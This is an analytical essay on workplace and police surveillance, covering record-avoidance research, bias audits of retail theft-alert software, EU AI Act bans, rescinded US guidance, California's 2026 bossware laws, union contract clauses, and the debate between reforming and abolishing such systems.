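Employment and tax records can help immigration officers find people who work without permission. A delivery company, for example, may have a courier's name, face, hours and location. An honest tax return can also reveal where an undocumented immigrant works. In 2012 the US tax agency had a policy of not sharing data with ICE, so that people would not suffer for paying their taxes. But the government keeps the returns, so the people who filed them lose this protection if the policy changes.

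### Who stays away from hospitals, banks and jobs

Brayne asked whether people who have dealt with the police avoid institutions that keep records, which she calls "system avoidance". Her main source was a national survey that had followed Americans since they were at school. The stage she used most had 15,170 respondents aged 18 to 26, about 19 per cent of whom had at least been stopped and questioned by police.

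The survey asked about drug use, theft, violence, impulsiveness, education and family background, so Brayne could match people who had been arrested, convicted or jailed with people who had not been but seemed equally likely to be.

| What people reported | Arrested, convicted or jailed | Similar people who were not |
|---|---|---|
| Went without medical care they needed | 32% | 28% |
| Had no bank account | 41% | 30% |
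| Neither in school nor working | 16% | 13% |
| Did no volunteer work | 75% | 75% |
| Took part in no religious group activities | 84% | 82% |

Hospitals, banks, schools and formal employers have to keep detailed records, while churches and volunteer groups mostly do not. Brayne found statistically significant gaps only in the first three rows. All five should show a gap if arrest simply made people withdraw from everything, or if people who get arrested seldom join anything.

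The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because only the gap in bank accounts is large. In another version of the analysis, arrest or more serious contact raised the odds of missing medical care by 19 per cent and of taking no part in religious groups by 18 per cent. Only the first increase was statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size.

Her comparison of the same people over time is more persuasive. Those who had a first arrest, conviction or jail term between two surveys had 48 per cent higher odds of going without needed care and 41 per cent higher odds of having no job. Their volunteering and religious activity hardly changed. In a second national survey, such contact with the justice system raised the odds of losing a bank account by 90 per cent.

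Brayne says her data could not directly test why people stayed away. For jobs, the obvious alternative explanation is that employers rejected them after a background check. She tried to separate avoidance from rejection by looking at people who had been arrested but not convicted, though she concedes that employers can find some arrests online. Rejection is a weaker explanation for medical care, because doctors cannot refuse patients for having a record. Some people may have been unable to pay for care, although the comparison accounted for insurance.

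Brayne argues that avoidance widens racial inequality because the police stop and arrest Black and Latino people more often. However, Remster and Kramer (2018) used the same survey in *Race, space, and surveillance* and found that avoidance was not specific to men of colour. According to a summary in The Society Pages, avoidance tended to be stronger in mostly minority neighbourhoods, and people whom police had stopped were also more likely to attend rallies or contact officials. Fear of records can therefore affect anyone who has had contact with the police, but it will do more damage in places where more people have had that contact.

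### What a fair accusation would require

Employers have good reasons to want some of these records. A cashier who steals from one shop may steal from the next, which has no other way of knowing about the earlier theft. Richard Mellor of the National Retail Federation told Clifford and Silver-Greenberg that retailers do not want to hire "somebody that they might have a problem with". A client with dementia cannot check an aide's past herself, which is a good reason for someone else to do it. Accurate records can also help workers whom employers would otherwise suspect, as drug tests seem to have helped some Black applicants.

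But a record is useful for these purposes only if it is true and belongs to the right person. Mellor said stores train their security staff to get accurate admissions, but conceded that if an admission is inaccurate, "your options for getting it out of a database are slim". The Act already requires screeners to investigate disputes free of charge, and whoever supplied a false record must correct it. This process works reasonably well for a mistaken name, because the applicant can produce identification, but badly for a theft accusation, because the shop that made the accusation is also the main source of evidence.

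A worker accused of theft would need to see the evidence before she signed anything, know that other employers might read her statement, and be free to leave the room or call someone. If she disputed the accusation, someone who did not work for the shop would have to hear both sides before the entry went to anyone else. A later employer would need to read her reply along with the entry and keep the job open while she challenged it. DuBois cites a case in which an employer put an application on hold for this reason.

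Hearings would cost money, so some retailers would stop reporting small cases, though they would still have good reason to hold a hearing when they had lost thousands of dollars to one cashier. A shop that had lost $34.97 might decide a hearing was not worth the trouble, in which case Goode could have applied to Family Dollar without a record of theft.

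## Laws, union contracts, audits and abolition

Audits aim to reduce a surveillance system's errors, while laws mostly restrict what people may do with its output. If shops had to hold a hearing before they reported a theft, for example, fewer false accusations would follow workers from job to job, but the till software would make as many mistakes as before. Union contracts and public votes give the people a system tracks more say, and abolitionists want to get rid of the system.

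### What a bias audit can find

A bias audit compares a system's results for different groups. Since 2023, New York City has required one from employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects, then divides that share by the highest share for any group. If a tool picks 30 per cent of white applicants and 20 per cent of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.67. The rule does not cover tools for disciplining or firing people.

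Theft alerts are harder to audit. Suppose a chain has 1,000 Black cashiers and 1,000 white cashiers, all honest. Its software flags 20 per cent of the cashiers on the service desk and 2 per cent of the rest, whatever their race. Managers have put 300 of the Black cashiers and 100 of the white cashiers on the service desk.

| | Black cashiers flagged | White cashiers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Service desk | 60 of 300 | 20 of 100 |
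| Other tills | 14 of 700 | 18 of 900 |
| Total | 74 of 1,000 | 38 of 1,000 |

An auditor who compares all the cashiers will find that the software wrongly flags Black cashiers almost twice as often, but one who compares only cashiers doing the same job will find no difference. Both results are correct, and the chain needs both to see that the gap comes from how managers assign work. The chain could then set the software to compare service-desk staff only with one another. If that cut the share of them wrongly flagged to 2 per cent, the software would wrongly flag 20 people in each racial group, and 72 fewer honest cashiers would face an investigation.

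A single shop could not find this out on its own, because with 20 cashiers of each race it would expect one or two flags in one group and about one in the other, too few to tell a pattern from chance.

The example is also unrealistically easy, because the auditor knows that everyone is honest. A real auditor relies on records of confessions and dismissals, and if managers press Black cashiers harder to confess, those records will make the flags look accurate. The auditor must also choose between measures of fairness that can conflict when base rates differ. An audit of the software alone would miss a decision like Rite Aid's to put facial recognition mainly in areas where many residents were not white. No audit can settle whether a shop should investigate people for being unlike their colleagues.

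### Europe's two bans

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, and two of these bans, in force since 2 February 2025, directly concern carceral logic.

The EU's AI Act bars employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers a call centre that uses a camera to detect resentment in its clerks, but not a haulage company that uses one to detect sleepy drivers, because the Act's preamble distinguishes emotions from physical states such as pain and fatigue.

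The other ban covers AI that predicts, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. It does not apply to software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

This second ban covers only predictions about individuals, so it generally does not apply to a map like PredPol's. The word "solely" also lets a police force argue that it combined the profile with other evidence. The British forces that Amnesty criticised are outside the EU, so the Act does not bind them.

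### What US agencies withdrew

American workers have no comparable national protection. The federal Wiretap Act generally prohibits intercepting calls and messages unless one party consents, but GAO notes that it does not cover tracking devices. Several agencies had issued guidance on how other existing laws applied to workplace monitoring, but since January 2025 they have rescinded it or taken it down for review.

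| Agency | What the guidance covered | What the agency did |
|---|---|---|
| National Labor Relations Board | Monitoring that could stop workers organising (2022) | Rescinded it in February 2025 |
| Department of Labor | Good practice for AI monitoring, including human oversight and a way to correct data (2024) | Removed it from its website by January 2025 |
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | Fair treatment of disabled workers when employers use algorithms (2022) | Removed it while checking it against an executive order |
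| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Workers' rights over background dossiers and surveillance-based scores (2024) | Rescinded it in May 2025 |

The White House science office published accounts from workers and others about automated monitoring. By July 2025, the accounts were no longer on its website.

Labour board officials said they withdrew their guidance to concentrate on the agency's core mission, and the consumer bureau cited the burden on businesses. The withdrawals did not repeal any law, and some of the guidance had been tentative. The labour board's memo, for example, set out a legal test that its general counsel only planned to ask the board to adopt.

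The loss of the consumer bureau's guidance may matter most. The guidance explained that when an employer buys a score based on surveillance of a worker, the Fair Credit Reporting Act may entitle the worker to notice and a chance to dispute errors. Workers can still make that argument, but they no longer have a regulator's document to support it.

### California's laws of 2026

California has gone further than any other state. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed four laws on AI and monitoring at work, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The state's union federation sponsored two of them, SB 947 and SB 951. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both because of compliance costs and possible penalties. SB 951 requires employers to disclose in layoff notices when AI is wholly or substantially the cause. Newsom had vetoed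 SB 947's predecessor in October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB7* (2025).

SB 947 matters most for workers whom software flags for possible wrongdoing. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the final text, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the result, and the employer must drop any result the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The worker gets written notice with the decision and can then ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

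This would give the honest cashier on the service desk some protection, because a reviewer who checked the rota would see why she had so many voids, and the employer could not then use the misleading score. But the law also lets the reviewer corroborate a score with the data that produced it, so a hurried manager could open the till record, see that the voids happened and dismiss her anyway.

The rule has the same weakness as the Kentucky ruling on uncorroborated face matches, because both depend on what counts as corroboration. A rota or a witness is a much better check than a second look at the same file.

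SB 947 gives workers no right to correct the data or appeal the decision. An earlier analysis, California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026), describes a stronger bill that gave workers access to their own data and covered deactivation, when an app locks out a gig worker. The final rules for employers cover only discipline and termination, not hiring, so they would not have helped Keesha Goode when Family Dollar looked her up in a theft database.

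The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. That is a small sum for a large retailer, but the law's provision on the burden of proof should help workers considerably. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to discipline a worker, the employer has to prove that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the system. Without this provision, the worker would have to prove how the company made the decision, even though the company holds all the records.

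The two Assembly bills are narrower. The text of AB 1883 in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) bars employers from using AI surveillance to infer emotions or collect data from workers' nervous systems. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) says the bill takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that its $500 penalties could add up if the state counts each worker or each use separately. The May version also covered inferences from the way someone walks, inferences about legally protected activity and some uses of facial recognition, according to the California Assembly's analysis, *AB 1883* (2026). Protected activity includes union organising, so workers lost a significant safeguard when legislators narrowed the bill. The Senate also removed workers' right to sue, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*.

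AB 1331 bans monitoring in workplace bathrooms and lets workers leave tracking devices outside, with some exceptions. But the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) allows employers to check when someone enters and leaves, so an employer could still work out that a warehouse worker had spent nine minutes in the bathroom.

KQED's *California’s New AI ‘Bossware’ Laws Are About to Take Effect* (2026) says it is unclear how many employers realise that software they already use may break the new rules.

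### *Bossware Comes to California*

Two weeks after the signing, the Labor Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and a coalition of research and labour groups published *Bossware Comes to California*. "Bossware" is a nickname for software and devices that monitor workers. According to *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026), the report draws on the experiences of 25 California workers in fields including healthcare, warehousing, cleaning and hospitality, and names dozens of products. Víctor Sánchez, who runs one of the coalition's groups, told Lansing that some workers had lost their jobs and could not find out whom to talk to about it. SB 947 addresses that problem directly by requiring the notice to name a contact.

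Lansing concludes from twenty-five accounts that bossware is widespread. Those accounts can show what happens to workers, but large surveys are better evidence of how often it happens. In a 2025 survey of 18,429 American adults, cited by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, about 42 per cent of employees said that technology monitored their performance at least a little.

The coalition calls the new laws a start. It also wants workers to be able to appeal decisions, correct their data and enforce their own rights, none of which SB 947 lets them do, and it wants employers to stop using bossware in intrusive and harmful ways. Annette Bernhardt of the Labor Center is more enthusiastic. She told Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, that the laws were "a breakthrough moment in tech policy", but she agrees that much remains to be done.

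### Van Oort's three tests

In 2023 three US senators proposed the Stop Spying Bosses Act, which would have made employers disclose their monitoring and banned some kinds of it. Van Oort called it a good start but, based on what she had seen in shops and at the loss-prevention conference, objected that it overlooked data about people other than workers, the outside companies that supply the tools, and the sharing of workers' data with police and immigration officers. It would be useful to check any law on workplace monitoring for the same gaps.

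| Does the law reach... | Federal bill of 2023 | California's SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| Data about other groups? | Mostly not | Only when an automated system uses it to discipline or dismiss someone |
| Outside vendors? | Yes | Indirectly, because the employer is responsible whoever built the system |
| Sharing with police? | Partly | No |

The bill text in AGORA's *Stop Spying Bosses Act* (2023) covers vendors more fully than Van Oort's criticism suggests. Its bans apply to companies that an employer uses for surveillance, and employers would have had to name those companies to workers.

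Van Oort's first objection is stronger. The bill covers data that can be linked to a worker, including customers' ratings of that worker, but a door counter that records 40 shoppers at noon identifies no employee. A manager could still use the count to cut someone's shift. Van Oort suggests fair scheduling laws, which New York and Los Angeles have adopted. These laws protect workers from the effects of the data without anyone having to decide whose data it is.

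The bill would have barred employers from selling or licensing workers' data to government bodies, including the police, except where other law allowed it. But its definition of "third party" excludes government, so its rule on transfers to third parties would not have applied to a shop that gave a detective a cashier's file for free. The loss-prevention conference encouraged retailers to build that kind of friendly relationship with the police.

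The 2026 House version, U.S. Congress' *Stop Spying Bosses Act* (2026), again leaves government out of the definition. It extends "collecting" data to include buying or receiving it, which covers more of what employers get from outside. Like the 2023 bill, it would generally bar employers from using workers' data to find out their immigration status. A Senate version went to committee on 18 June 2026, according to U.S. Congress' record. EPIC has endorsed it along with the No Robot Bosses Act, which would let workers choose human review over management by algorithm.

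A complete ban on sharing would go too far, since a shop with good evidence of a large theft should be able to report it. Van Oort demands, at a minimum, that employers disclose when data may go to other companies or institutions. A legislature could also require the employer to name a specific suspected offence, hand over only the relevant records and keep a list of what it sent. The worker's lawyer would then know where to look for a mistake.

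### Union contracts and council votes

Unions can bargain over monitoring without waiting for a legislature to act. In March 2026 the Washington Center for Equitable Growth published a survey of 1,634 American union members, conducted in early 2025. Thirty-eight per cent said their contract had at least one clause on automated management or surveillance. Clauses requiring employers to tell workers about the tools were the most common, and clauses giving workers access to the data were the rarest.

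Black and Hispanic members were more likely than others to report such a clause, as were younger members and those with less formal education. By workers' own accounts, 38 per cent had a clause and more than 40 per cent were unsure what their contract contained, so at most 22 per cent can have said they had none. This does not support the report's claim that a majority lack these clauses, and the true share with one could be well above 38 per cent.

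The protection is also poorly distributed. Clauses were common in finance, construction, transport and the postal service, and least common in education and retail, so the shop workers whose tills produce exception reports are among the union members least likely to have one. Only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union, so clauses that cover 38 per cent of members reach about 4 per cent of employees.

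Employers can use the same tools to keep unions out. Surveys of organisers found that employers used them to discourage organising in 14 per cent of private-sector union elections in 1999–2003 and 32 per cent in 2016–2021. This makes the loss of the safeguard in AB 1883 more serious, because workers who fear that software will identify them as organisers may never secure a union contract.

A union contract can give workers a way to challenge a firing, which a disclosure rule does not. Rite Aid rehired Victoria Goodman after her union filed a grievance over the theft entry that had led to her firing. Notice alone would have told her why Rite Aid fired her, but the grievance procedure gave her someone to argue her case and required the company to answer. California's SB 947 could weaken or strengthen this advantage, because a union may waive the law in its contract if the contract provides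 its own protection from management by algorithm. A strong union could trade the law's description of data for access to the data itself, while a weak one might give up more than it gained.

Residents have no union to bargain with the police on their behalf. Some American cities, including Oakland, require police to get the council's approval in public before buying surveillance technology. A council that also demanded yearly records of use might have discovered early that officers in a place like Plainfield hardly looked at their crime forecasts. But a council answers to a majority of voters, who may be happy to have cameras in a neighbourhood where they don't live.

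### Cancelled systems and their replacements

Abolitionists can point to several systems that police have dropped. Chicago ended its heat list in late 2019, and Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, citing the cost.

A practice can continue after a product is cancelled. SoundThinking, for example, began moving PredPol's remaining customers to its own forecasting software. The Esteem settlement and the ban on facial recognition at Rite Aid also left other companies free to continue similar practices.

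Chicago also switched off its gunshot sensors in September 2024. Supporters had warned that wounded people would lie undiscovered and that violence would rise. Killings fell in 2025, but they also fell in many other American cities, so the drop does not show that the sensors were useless. It does weaken the argument that the city could not manage without them. Ambulance records could show whether wounded people waited longer for help.

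A city that wants to end a practice therefore has to describe the practice in its ban. An order to stop buying PredPol leaves a department free to buy another forecasting program. A ban on using past crime records to rank blocks for patrol would cover both, but it would also stop a sergeant from sending officers to a street after three burglaries. Drafters would have to decide whether they object to the software, the ranking or the patrol.

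### Does repair make a tool harder to remove?

Abolitionists object to audits and safeguards because a repaired tool is easier to defend. They argue that once an audit finds a fault and the vendor fixes it, the vendor can advertise that the product passed its audit, and hesitant buyers go ahead. They also argue that critics who focused on the error rate have little left to say when it falls, even if they had objected all along to treating cashiers or teenagers as suspects. Benjamin's concept of the New Jim Code includes designs promoted as fixes for bias for a similar reason.

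The notice SB 947 requires must tell a dismissed worker that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the result. An employer could later use the notice as proof that it treated her fairly, even if the review took thirty seconds.

The argument is a prediction about what buyers and courts will do, so it could be wrong. Researchers could test it by checking whether monitoring products sell faster and dismissed workers lose more cases after an audit rule takes effect. Until they do, reformers can fairly say that honest cashiers are better off with 40 false flags than with 112.

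Legislators have already accepted the abolitionist argument in one area. AB 1883 bans employers from using AI surveillance to read emotions, with no exemption for software that is accurate or treats every race equally. Politicians who would never vote to replace the police can support abolishing a single use like this.

Reformers answer that someone still has to make the decision after a tool is removed. A judge without a risk score still has to rule on bail, and a shop manager without an exception report still has suspicions about who is stealing. Those judgments may be just as biased, and Virginia's sentencing records and the child protection experiment both suggest that a score can limit such bias. Officers' private suspicions are also much harder to check than Chicago's heat list, which journalists could examine because it was a database.

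This is the reformers' best argument, and it is a strong reason not to cancel a score and change nothing else. Its weakness is that records can be kept without making predictions. British police don't need forecasting software to record whom they stop, and Amnesty built much of its case on those figures. A retailer could likewise require managers to record whom they investigate, why, and what they found, then publish the results by race. That would open managers' hunches to scrutiny without ranking anyone.

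After a surveillance tool is abolished, someone still has to decide what happens to the people it used to sort. If Cook County abolished ankle tags, some defendants would be free of house arrest, but others would go back to jail unless the county also limited judges' power to send them there.
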